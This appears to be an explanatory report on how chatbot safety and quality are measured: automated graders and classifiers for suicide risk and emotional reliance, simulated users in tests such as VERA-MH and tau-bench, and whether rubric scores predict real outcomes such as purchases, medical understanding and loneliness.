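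Others who repeat these figures tend to use stronger wording than the original source. OpenAI wrote that 0.15% of users showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the figure as evidence that some users have developed, or are at risk of developing, pathological emotional dependence. A classifier can detect affectionate language in messages, but dependence also involves craving and distress that a user may never mention.

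The automated scores come from tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines the metric as the share of replies that contain nothing disallowed by the relevant policy, so a vague or unhelpful reply could pass. OpenAI also built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August model's 27% doesn't mean it failed most distressed users.

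Choosing test cases in this way can exaggerate the improvement. If a developer collects conversations in which the old model failed, partly by chance, almost any new model will do better on them, because it will tend to fail in other conversations. The improvement in the self-harm score also varied with the test. The score rose by 14 percentage points in the blog post, but in the addendum it rose by about 6 points in a test of users expressing intent and 8.5 in a test of requests for instructions.

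For mental health, the automated scores imply that non-compliant replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while clinicians found a reduction of 39%. For emotional reliance, the reductions were 94% and 42%. These gaps do not measure grader error alone, because the automated comparison used the August version of GPT-5 as the older model and the clinicians' comparison used GPT-4o.

The different baselines don't easily explain the gap. OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer non-ideal replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o did. If GPT-4o also did worse than GPT-5 on the October tests, using it as the baseline should have made the clinicians' figure larger. The choice of test cases may explain some of the gap, and clinicians may have objected to replies that complied with the taxonomy. OpenAI could settle this by having clinicians and the grader score the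 same replies from the same two models.

Clinicians also disagreed with one another, reaching the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. How far this exceeds chance depends on the share of replies they considered undesirable, which the post doesn't state. If they considered half undesirable, 74% agreement would give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.48. Kappa would be only 0.19 if the share was a fifth, because they would then agree 68% of the time by chance. An automated grader can't agree closely with all the experts when they disagree this much, so a compliance score of 97% partly reflects OpenAI's choice of whose standard to use.

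### The affective-use classifiers

OpenAI had begun to measure emotional reliance some months earlier. In a joint study with the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used 25 classifiers, each a prompt to a language model, on more than 3 million conversations. Five broad classifiers look for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, problems with self-esteem and potential dependence. Another 20 look for more specific cues:

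- 12 read the user's messages, for example for affection or requests for support.
- 6 read the chatbot's messages, for example for personal questions or pet names such as "honey".
- 2 read a user's message together with the reply.

A specific classifier runs only if a related broad one has returned a positive result. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations contain little emotion. But if the broad classifiers miss a lonely user, the software records "no" for all the specific cues without running the classifiers for them.

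Long conversations create the opposite error. In part of the study, the software checked every message and flagged the whole conversation if any message matched. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of messages and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 10% of conversations with ten messages and 63% of those with a hundred. Heavy users would then look more emotional just because they write more. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this. For ordinary ChatGPT users, the model instead classified each conversation as a whole.

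The researchers had little direct evidence that their classifiers were accurate. They checked each one on a small set of internal examples, and to protect privacy, nobody read the ordinary users' conversations. They present the results as descriptive statistics about usage patterns, not as precise labels for individual conversations.

The paper's best evidence for its classifiers is a comparison with users' survey answers. The comparison covered about 400 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode who held most of their conversations in English. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations flagged for affection, for seeking support and for attributing human qualities to the chatbot. This suggests that the classifiers detect real differences between groups of users, but someone can call a chatbot a friend without being dependent on it.

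The study also included a randomised trial, in which participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, social contact, emotional dependence and problematic use. Participants who started out lonelier had more conversations with emotional cues, and those with more social contact had fewer. The researchers saw no similar pattern for initial emotional dependence or problematic use. The classifiers therefore reflected loneliness better than dependence or problematic use, which would worry a developer more.

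The trial also showed that comparing flag rates between products can mislead when users choose the product themselves. In an early sample of real use, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, the classifiers for the chatbot's messages flagged text conversations most often. In the earlier sample, people who wanted an emotional conversation had apparently been choosing voice.

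### Checks on real chat logs

Several studies from 2026 compared classifiers with human readings of real conversations. In one, Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 600 of 20,000 conversations with Ash. Clinicians who couldn't see the automated labels found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language-model judge flagged all six and wrongly flagged five others, so its specificity was 99.2% and its precision 55%. This is a good result for a tool that passes conversations to clinicians for review, but the precision would be far lower on a general chatbot, where such conversations are rarer.

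Six cases are also too few to establish the sensitivity, which could plausibly be as low as 54%. The small number also weakens the study's main safety claim. Ash gave crisis resources in all six, and the researchers estimate with 95% confidence that it fails to do so in at most 0.50% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involve suicide or self-harm, so a 0.50% failure rate would mean that Ash gave no crisis resources in about half of them.

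The wider audit of the 20,000 conversations shows why developers should report detection and replies separately. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that Ash's own safety classifier had missed, but the chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of them. Judged by its classifier alone, Ash would have looked much more dangerous than it was in these conversations. But a report that covered only the replies would have hidden the classifier's weakness.

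McBain and colleagues tested their classifier on 370 WildChat conversations and found a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a precision of 67%. If the specificity was the same across all 620,699 conversations, false alarms alone could account for almost all of the 4.90% that the classifier flagged under the broad definition. The three accuracy figures imply that about 10% of the test conversations concerned mental health, so the sample seems to have been atypical, and the specificity may have been higher in the full collection. Either way, the published range of 4.84% to 4.95% covers only sampling error and greatly understates the uncertainty.

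Strict cut-offs can reduce false alarms. Moore and colleagues reviewed every message their grader flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69 of 81, a precision of 85%. For violent thoughts, they confirmed 82 of 133, or 62%. Telling role-play from sincere statements had been a persistent difficulty. They didn't search all the unflagged messages for missed cases, and they warn that users may refer to suicide in euphemisms.

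Across all 28 codes, the grader's kappa with the majority of human annotators was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the annotators. The grader had flagged half of the messages in that test, so the figures don't describe its performance on typical messages. Moore and colleagues recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about any claim of prevalence based on language-model labels.

Emotional language can also accompany a practical request. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) tested a classifier that sorts conversations into asking, doing and expressing. The classifier found 78% of the conversations that a human reader had labelled as expressing, but only 35% of the conversations it labelled as expressing belonged in that category. Many of the misclassified ones mixed a personal disclosure with a request for information or help. The researchers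 therefore treat their estimate of how often people use ChatGPT to express themselves as an upper bound.

### Risk that builds over many messages

A classifier that reads one message at a time can miss a risk that depends on earlier ones. One Ash user invented a code in which symbols stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user wrote only in this code, the safety classifier didn't trigger. Moore's grader, which was given three earlier messages, would have had the same difficulty if the user had explained the code before those messages.

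OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. By October, the company reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures.

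Some risks are visible only when separate conversations are read together. Suppose a user writes on Monday that he wants to hurt a former colleague, then opens a new chat on Thursday and asks when the colleague's gym closes. A grader given only the second chat would have no reason to flag the question or a helpful answer.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to deal with this. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about serious warning signs, and ChatGPT can use this "safety summary" in later conversations for a limited time. The company reported these improvements in how often its models gave the intended safe reply:

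| Test conversations | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The post doesn't give the starting rates, so these percentages are hard to interpret. If they are relative improvements, a 50% gain could mean that the share of safe replies rose from 20% to 30%, which would leave most replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also designed the test conversations to resemble high-risk situations, so the results don't show how often the system helps in real use.

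In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because an error in a summary can affect several later conversations. If a summary described a novelist's plot as a real plan, ChatGPT might answer the novelist's next few questions too cautiously. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without summaries in ordinary chats, but few of the people in such a test would have had a false summary.

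Longer histories contain information that single messages lack. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people who had also filled in a standard depression questionnaire. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms sought support in 11.3% of the conversations examined for support-seeking, compared with 5.3% for the others. They also used ChatGPT more late at night and returned to mental health topics in more months. Yet ChatGPT suggested professional help at nearly the same rate in both groups' health-related conversations (16.9% and 16.0%). GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels for seeking support and suggesting help, and the researchers hadn't validated them.

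Such differences between groups are not enough to identify individuals. The best model used the kinds of words people wrote to predict who had at least moderate symptoms. It ranked a random person with such symptoms above a random person without them 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It flagged 49% of the people with these symptoms, and 34% of everyone it flagged had them, compared with 25% of all participants. A language model given the full histories might do better, but Sehgal and colleagues conclude that their model is too weak to justify secretly screening users.

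In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and promised that it would notify parents about dangerous chats. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated that October, reports that testers received no alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. The result doesn't show whether a classifier missed the messages or a later step failed.

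## Test conversations with simulated users

A grader can judge only the conversations it receives. Before release, a new version of a chatbot hasn't talked to real users, so the developer has to get test conversations from somewhere else. If these conversations leave out the situations in which the chatbot fails, even a perfect grader will give it a high score.

### Three sources of conversations

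| Source | Who writes the user's messages | What the new chatbot writes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transcript | A person or a model, in advance | The final reply | The user can't respond to it |
| Simulated user | A language model, during the test | Every reply | The model may not behave like a person |
| Recorded real conversation | Real users | Nothing, until people use it | It shows how an earlier chatbot behaved |

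Fixed transcripts, which HealthBench uses, are inexpensive and give every chatbot the same test. But suppose Tom asks for a resignation letter and the new chatbot responds by asking whether his employer owes him any money. The test ends before Tom can answer, so nobody learns how the chatbot would have used the information. In longer transcripts, the earlier replies come from another source, so the new chatbot never has to deal with its own mistakes.

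Developers can also pay people to chat with the new version. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 paid participants held 909 conversations with nine models, getting help with maths problems or with writing a document. The maths conversations cost an average of $5.33 each and the writing conversations $6.50, compared with about 10 cents for a simulated conversation.

### How a simulation runs

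A test with a simulated Tom would need five things:

1. **A persona.** The developer instructs a language model to play an angry office worker who writes short messages.
2. **Hidden facts.** The model also learns that Tom has no other job and that his company will pay a bonus on Friday. It should mention these only if asked.
3. **Turns.** Software sends the simulated user's message to the chatbot, adds the reply to the transcript and asks the simulated user for the next message.
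4. **A stopping rule.** In the in-car test by Negi and colleagues, a conversation ends after 8 or 10 turns. It can end earlier if every goal has been completed or dropped and at least half the turns are used up.
5. **Scoring.** A grader scores the last reply, each reply separately or the whole conversation.

The test needs a conversation because the chatbot has to ask for the hidden facts. A chatbot that asks about money owed will find out about the bonus, and one that doesn't will just write the letter. If the simulated Tom mentions the bonus in his first message, both chatbots will probably warn him, and the test won't distinguish between them.

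The simulated user's instructions can greatly change the measured failure rate. Using the same judge, Negi and colleagues found failures in 19.2% of conversations when the simulated drivers had no special strategy, and in 82.7% when they were looking for faults, for example by gradually adding constraints. The second method is better for finding bugs, but neither percentage estimates how often the assistant fails real drivers.

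A poor simulated user can also make a chatbot look bad. In *Development of an Evaluation System for a Fan-Engagement Chat Application*, Fujita, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots that imitate performers. Three scored 5 out of 5 for memory when Gemini 2.5 Flash played the fan, but 2 when a much smaller model did. The smaller model often wrote nonsense. Each pairing had only one ten-turn conversation, so some of the difference may be chance.

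### Counting bad replies or bad conversations

If a chatbot breaks a policy in 2% of its replies and these failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a conversation with n replies is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Replies in the conversation | Conversations with at least one violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |

A developer could truthfully report either 2% or 33% for the same chatbot. Raising the limit from 20 replies to 30 would increase the second figure to 45%.

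Failures are rarely independent, because a chatbot that has accepted a false premise tends to keep building on it. If 2% of replies are bad in 1,000 conversations of 20 replies each, there are 400 bad replies. They could all be in 20 conversations (2% of the total) or spread across 400 (40%). A developer therefore can't work out how many conversations went wrong from the percentage of bad replies alone.

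Counting bad replies instead of bad conversations can rank two chatbots in the wrong order. If chatbot A's 400 bad replies fall in 50 conversations and chatbot B's 200 bad replies fall in 200 conversations, B has half as many bad replies but four times as many bad conversations.

Counting bad replies also misses failures that are visible only across several replies, such as when a chatbot responds kindly to a suicidal user 20 times but never asks whether they are safe.

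### VERA-MH, a test for suicide safety

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Clinicians and engineers at Spring Health, a mental health company, developed it. The current version, described in *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), uses simulated users because scripted messages can't be adapted to what the chatbot writes, and having people pretend to be suicidal would be expensive and raise ethical questions.

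Of the 100 personas, 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk, who serve as controls. They also differ in age, isolation, recent triggers and how openly they disclose their thoughts. Each persona has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. Early simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers now instruct them to match the persona's language and to leave if the chatbot stops being useful, and many leave in apparent frustration.

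A language-model judge then rates each conversation on five dimensions:

- Detects potential risk: does the chatbot notice signs of possible suicide risk?
- Confirms risk: does it ask clarifying questions about that risk?
- Guides to human care: does it direct the user to human support when needed?
- Supportive conversation: is it supportive, without validating harmful ideas?
- Follows AI boundaries: does it acknowledge its limits and avoid encouraging harmful behaviour?

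The possible ratings are "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant". The judge reaches these ratings by answering up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, about specific faults, starting with the most serious in each dimension. The first "yes" determines the rating for that dimension, and the judge moves on to the next. A chatbot gets "best practice" only if the judge finds none of the faults.

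This shows the developer what went wrong, but further faults in the same dimension are not recorded. The final result is a table of 20 percentages, one for each combination of dimension and rating. The percentages cover only the chatbot's text, so a pop-up with a crisis number or a system that alerts a human does not improve them.

### Reliable ratings of doubtful users

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) validated an earlier version with ten adult personas. The researchers simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians from a group of six, all of whom worked at Spring Health, independently rated each conversation. The researchers measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement like kappa but allows more than two raters.

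Agreement (alpha) was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between their consensus and the judge, GPT-4o. A consensus is easier to match than an individual, but alpha was still 0.76 when the researchers treated the judge as one more rater, so it was about as consistent as another clinician. This was a large improvement on the first attempt, in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), where the judge was too lenient and matched individual clinicians' ratings only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the dimension.

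The four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as judges still missed between 15% and 23% of the cases with a consensus rating of "high potential for harm" from the clinicians.

The simulated users did less well. On a scale from 1 to 5, clinicians gave them a median of 4 for how realistic they were as people with mental health concerns, but 3 for how realistically they communicated. The clinicians' estimates of suicide risk matched the persona's instructions in 72% of ratings. Their estimates of disclosure matched in only 36.5%, and random guessing among the three levels would have matched about a third of the time.

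Risk is hardest for a chatbot to notice in people who hide their thoughts. If a simulated user is told to disclose little and fails to follow that instruction, it discloses too much, which makes the test easier. Clinicians recorded a failure to notice risk in only 4 of 270 ratings. That may be because the chatbots are good at noticing risk, or because the simulated users made it obvious.

Suppose a chatbot notices risk in 98% of open users and 50% of guarded ones. It will score 93% in a test where 10% of the simulated users are guarded, but it will notice only 69% of real users at risk if 60% of them are guarded. The score would be misleading even if the judge labeled every conversation correctly. Comparing the judge's labels with clinicians' labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because the clinicians read the same simulated conversations.

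The clinicians' realism ratings are uncertain because, as Belli and colleagues note, therapists may be comparing the conversations with therapy sessions, whereas people are usually more direct with chatbots. The developers have since given simulated users a memory of their earlier statements, which seems to reduce repetition, but the validation doesn't cover that change. Comparing simulated conversations with real ones would be a better check, because real ones can contain things a persona's author is unlikely to think of, such as the Ash user's private code for self-harm.

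### How simulated users differ from people

The most direct comparisons give people and language models the same tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customers' bookings and orders. GPT-5.2 was the agent. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

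| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switching to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated customers also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, and they rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. Most general-purpose simulators inflated the agent's task completion rate, which was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

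Simulated customers are also poor substitutes for real customers in satisfaction surveys. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale but slightly underestimated task success.

Telling a simulator to be terse and impatient isn't enough to make it more realistic. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings and tested it as the simulator on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

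Simulated users also represent some people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), participants in four countries completed 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent. The study used equal numbers of tasks at six levels of success with simulated users, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. Among Americans, speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time and speakers of African American Vernacular English 39.4%. The simulated average was therefore close to the first group's success rate but more than 10 percentage points above the second's.

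The averages also don't show errors on individual tasks. American participants succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks that simulated users had never completed. Some of this gap is probably due to chance, because the researchers classified each task from only five simulated runs.

The causes of failure also differed. In a sample of failed conversations, the researchers blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of those with simulated users and 24.5% of those with human users. Human users more often caused the failure, for example through a misunderstanding. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might fix the agent's execution errors and neglect its handling of confused customers.

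The people in both studies were also role-playing, following written instructions about what to buy or change. Customers with their own money at stake may be even less patient.

### Whether the ranking of models survives

A developer choosing between two models may not need an accurate success rate, as long as the better model scores higher. Simulated users can be good enough for this. Dou and colleagues grouped their conversations by model and by task difficulty or document type, giving 27 groups per task. They compared participants' average ratings with a judge's ratings of simulated conversations.

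| Rank correlation with participants' ratings | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the real conversations | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Judge reads simulations with a basic prompt | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Judge reads simulations with user profiles | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The first row shows how well the judge does with real users, so the drop in the rows below roughly measures how much worse it does with simulated ones. With profiles, the drop was small for tutoring and larger for writing. The profiles described each participant's habits, such as message length and how they gave feedback. GPT-4o extracted them from the participants' real conversations, so a developer needs some real users before this method can work.

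A simulator can rank systems well without resembling people. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) ranked 12 search systems on three test collections and compared the results with official relevance judgments. On two of the collections, about 63 of the 66 pairs of systems were in the same order. Yet the simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. The ranking came from the model's judgments of the search results, not its imitation of a user, and it held when the researchers removed the persona.

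The unrealistic messages still distorted the absolute results. On turns where real users' searches found nothing relevant, the simulated users' searches found something 57% of the time. Only training the model on real users' messages removed the detectable bias. Rankings were also less reliable for similar systems. Among the six most similar systems on the third collection, the agreement in ranking could easily have been due to chance. A developer comparing this month's chatbot with last month's is usually comparing systems that are this similar.

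How human a simulated user seems is a poor guide to whether it ranks systems correctly. Zerhoudi (2026), in *SimEval-IR*, found a correlation of only 0.09 between the two across 48 results. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Of four existing sets of checks, two detected six of the faults, one detected five and one detected none. All four missed simulated users that favoured one agent, although this changed the agents' ranking.

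The researchers' checks caught all ten faults, but they had chosen the faults themselves. When they compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, the one from SimulatorArena ranked agents most accurately, while another imitated the users more faithfully. A developer therefore has to decide whether to use a simulator to rank models or to estimate how real users will fare.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

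## Whether quality scores predict what happens to users

Most of a conversation's consequences begin after it ends, so even the most realistic test conversation leaves them out. To learn whether a grader's scores predict user outcomes, researchers have to compare the scores with something measured outside the transcript.

### Rubric scores and purchases

The matchmaking study by Chen and colleagues tested whether quality scores predicted sales. Parents use the platform to find partners for their adult children, and consultants try to sell them a membership costing from 469 yuan a month to 1,688 yuan a year. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations between parents and human consultants on the seven-part rubric. Of these, 25 had led to a verified payment. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with payment.

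| Dimension | Rank correlation with payment | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need elicitation | 0.37 | 20% | 10% |
| Pacing | 0.35 | 20% | 40% |
| Empathy | 0.18 | 20% | 10% |
| Product accuracy | 0.16 | 10% | 15% |
| Objection handling | 0.14 | 15% | 15% |
| Brand consistency | 0.14 | 5% | 10% |
| Memory of the conversation | 0.02 | 10% | 0% |
| Total with original weights | 0.27 | | |
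| Total with new weights | 0.35 | | |

Only the correlations for need elicitation and pacing stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing seven dimensions. Among conversations of equal length, each extra point for pacing was associated with about three times the odds of payment, so longer conversations don't explain the pacing result.

The original total predicted payment less well than either need elicitation or pacing did alone. This can happen because a dimension unrelated to payment still moves the total up and down. If two scores vary equally, their average has a correlation with the outcome of

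(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2r₁₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are their separate correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose the first score has a correlation of 0.36 with payment, the second has none, and the two are unrelated. The average then has a correlation of 0.36 / √2 = 0.25. But if both had a correlation of 0.36, the average would reach 0.51, so averaging helps when each score adds useful information. In ToolTurns, similarly, credit for efficiency raised the quality score of a model that often left tasks unfinished.

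The paper calls the original total "equal-weighted", although its weights ranged from 5% to 20%. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.23, with missing scores treated slightly differently. The researchers didn't test whether the gap between the total's correlation and those of its best parts could be due to chance. With 60 conversations, an observed correlation of 0.27 is compatible with a true value from about 0.02 to 0.49.

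These correlations would also be weaker in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many buyers in their sample, but only about 0.5% of the 59,316 conversations in the company's logs led to a payment. If the gap in average scores between buyers and non-buyers were the same across those logs, the correlation between total score and payment would be only about 0.04, because even most high-scoring conversations would end without a sale.

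### Why new weights need new data

A developer who adjusts the weights in a quality score until the total fits past sales will also fit some chance patterns in those sales. The fair test is to fix the weights and then apply them to conversations that weren't used to choose them.

Chen and colleagues had designed their new weights using a pilot of 14 conversations, in which the reweighted total had a correlation of 0.61 with the customer's progress towards a purchase. In the 60 later conversations, its correlation with payment was 0.35. The researchers had also halved the weight of need elicitation because the pilot suggested it hardly mattered, but it was the best predictor in the larger sample.

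The researchers compared six sets of weights on the 60 conversations, so these weren't a completely fresh test either. They then ran a check in four rounds, each time choosing weights on 45 conversations and testing them on the other 15. Scores using the chosen weights had an average correlation of 0.29 with payment, compared with 0.18 for equal weights. The chosen weights did better in three of the four rounds, but the results varied so much between rounds that this advantage could still be due to chance.

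The pilot was also misleading about whether better conversations lead to sales. The 3 conversations that ended in a deal had an average quality score of 2.48 out of 5, lower than the 2.70 for the 11 that didn't. But human consultants had made all three deals, while an AI agent, which scored well for memory, had conducted ten of the other conversations. The human and AI conversations weren't comparable, because the researchers had favoured successful sales when choosing the former and high engagement when choosing the latter. In the later sample, which included only human consultants, buyers' conversations scored higher than non-buyers', by 2.82 to 2.46.

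Even that result doesn't show that better pacing causes sales. The judge read the transcript including the parents' replies, and a parent who already wants to buy makes any consultant look well paced. Scoring only the opening messages would reduce this problem, and randomly assigning consultants to different approaches would largely solve it. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with AI agents, since a dimension that separates good human consultants from bad ones may not separate good chatbots from bad ones.

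A sale that benefits the company may be bad for the customer. In a separate set of successful sales conversations, half showed trust problems after the purchase and 43% mentioned a refund. Some buyers were elderly parents who had paid on impulse late at night. A rubric tuned to predict payments could give its highest scores to conversations that lead to purchases customers later regret.

### Correct advice that users don't take away

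Studies of medical advice can measure whether people understand what may be wrong and what to do about it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants imagined themselves in one or two of ten medical situations, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They chose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

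The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
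| Mentioned by the model in its chat with the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named by the participant afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

A grader that gave credit for mentioning a relevant condition would have passed about two-thirds of these conversations, but participants named a relevant condition afterwards in only about a third. The comparison group, which did not use a chatbot, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one compared with participants who did. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases on average. Participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, with no detectable difference from the comparison group.

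Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants had to choose among them, and 38.7% of their own answers were correct, only slightly better than the models' whole list.

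Exam-style tests didn't predict these failures. The models sometimes scored above 80% on a medical licensing benchmark's questions about a condition when fewer than 20% of participants using them got the scenario about that condition right.

Simulated patients were little better at predicting how real participants would do. When language models played the participants, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%. If simulated patients' accuracy in choosing an action was 10 points higher in one scenario than in another, real participants' accuracy was only about 2 or 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. A developer who used these simulations to find the most dangerous scenarios would often have picked the wrong ones.

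The chatbots were from 2024, and newer models may ask better questions, so the percentages are probably out of date. The participants also had no symptoms of their own. Still, the study shows that testing what a chatbot knows may not reveal whether users learn it, and that a grader has to be checked against what users understood as well as what the chatbot wrote.

### Students, clinicians and patients

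Medical training may help people use a model's suggestions. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Students with the model gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without it. In one case, 85.3% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right, and none of those without it did.

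This is a large benefit on an outcome with a known correct answer. It shows that having a model helps, but not whether students with higher-scoring conversations make better diagnoses. To test that, researchers would have to compare scores and diagnoses among the students who used the model.

Higher quality ratings may not lead to a clear change in real patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients that randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan facilities to work with or without advice from a language model. Experts reviewed notes from 2,000 visits, and the notes of clinicians with the model had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan.

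Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and facilities, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the uncertainty ranged from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Median patient satisfaction was the same in both groups. The model may therefore have had a modest benefit, but the experts' ratings alone would have suggested a much clearer success.

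Part of the explanation may be that good advice often went unused. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 sampled urgent recommendations as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them. The model may also have improved the written notes more than the care itself. These graders were human, so replacing an automated grader with an expert isn't enough to ensure that scores predict outcomes.

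### Loneliness and dependence over four weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which compared classifier scores with changes in people's lives. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a professional-sounding voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

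Participants reported their loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and their emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5. The table compares these outcomes, adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, with one of the classifier scores for its replies.

| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Replies classified as empathetic | 47.4% | 28.5% | 42.7% |
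| Loneliness at the end, compared with text | | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Dependence at the end, compared with text | | −0.07 | −0.11 |

The text chatbot also most often reminded users to look after themselves and suggested spending time with other people. A developer choosing a version by these scores would have picked text, even though the engaging voice was linked to the least dependence when usage was held equal. One possible reason for the mismatch is that warm replies drew users into more emotional exchanges. The classifiers also processed only words, so they couldn't detect any benefit from the sound of a voice.

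The differences in outcomes were tiny, though, and adjusting for usage time makes them harder to interpret. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but the voice versions seem to have led people to talk for longer, so holding time constant could hide part of their effect. The advantages of voice also faded with heavier use, and people who used the neutral voice for longer socialised less than comparable text users.

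At the same level of use, people assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. A developer would have to decide whether loneliness or dependence matters more before judging which kind of conversation is better.

Across the whole study, heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. Lonely people may seek out a chatbot more, so this doesn't show that use caused the harm. Participants' starting state was by far the strongest predictor of their final state, and each extra point of loneliness at the start was associated with an extra 0.88 points at the end. Since lonelier participants had more emotional conversations, a classifier for emotional language could appear to predict later loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect.

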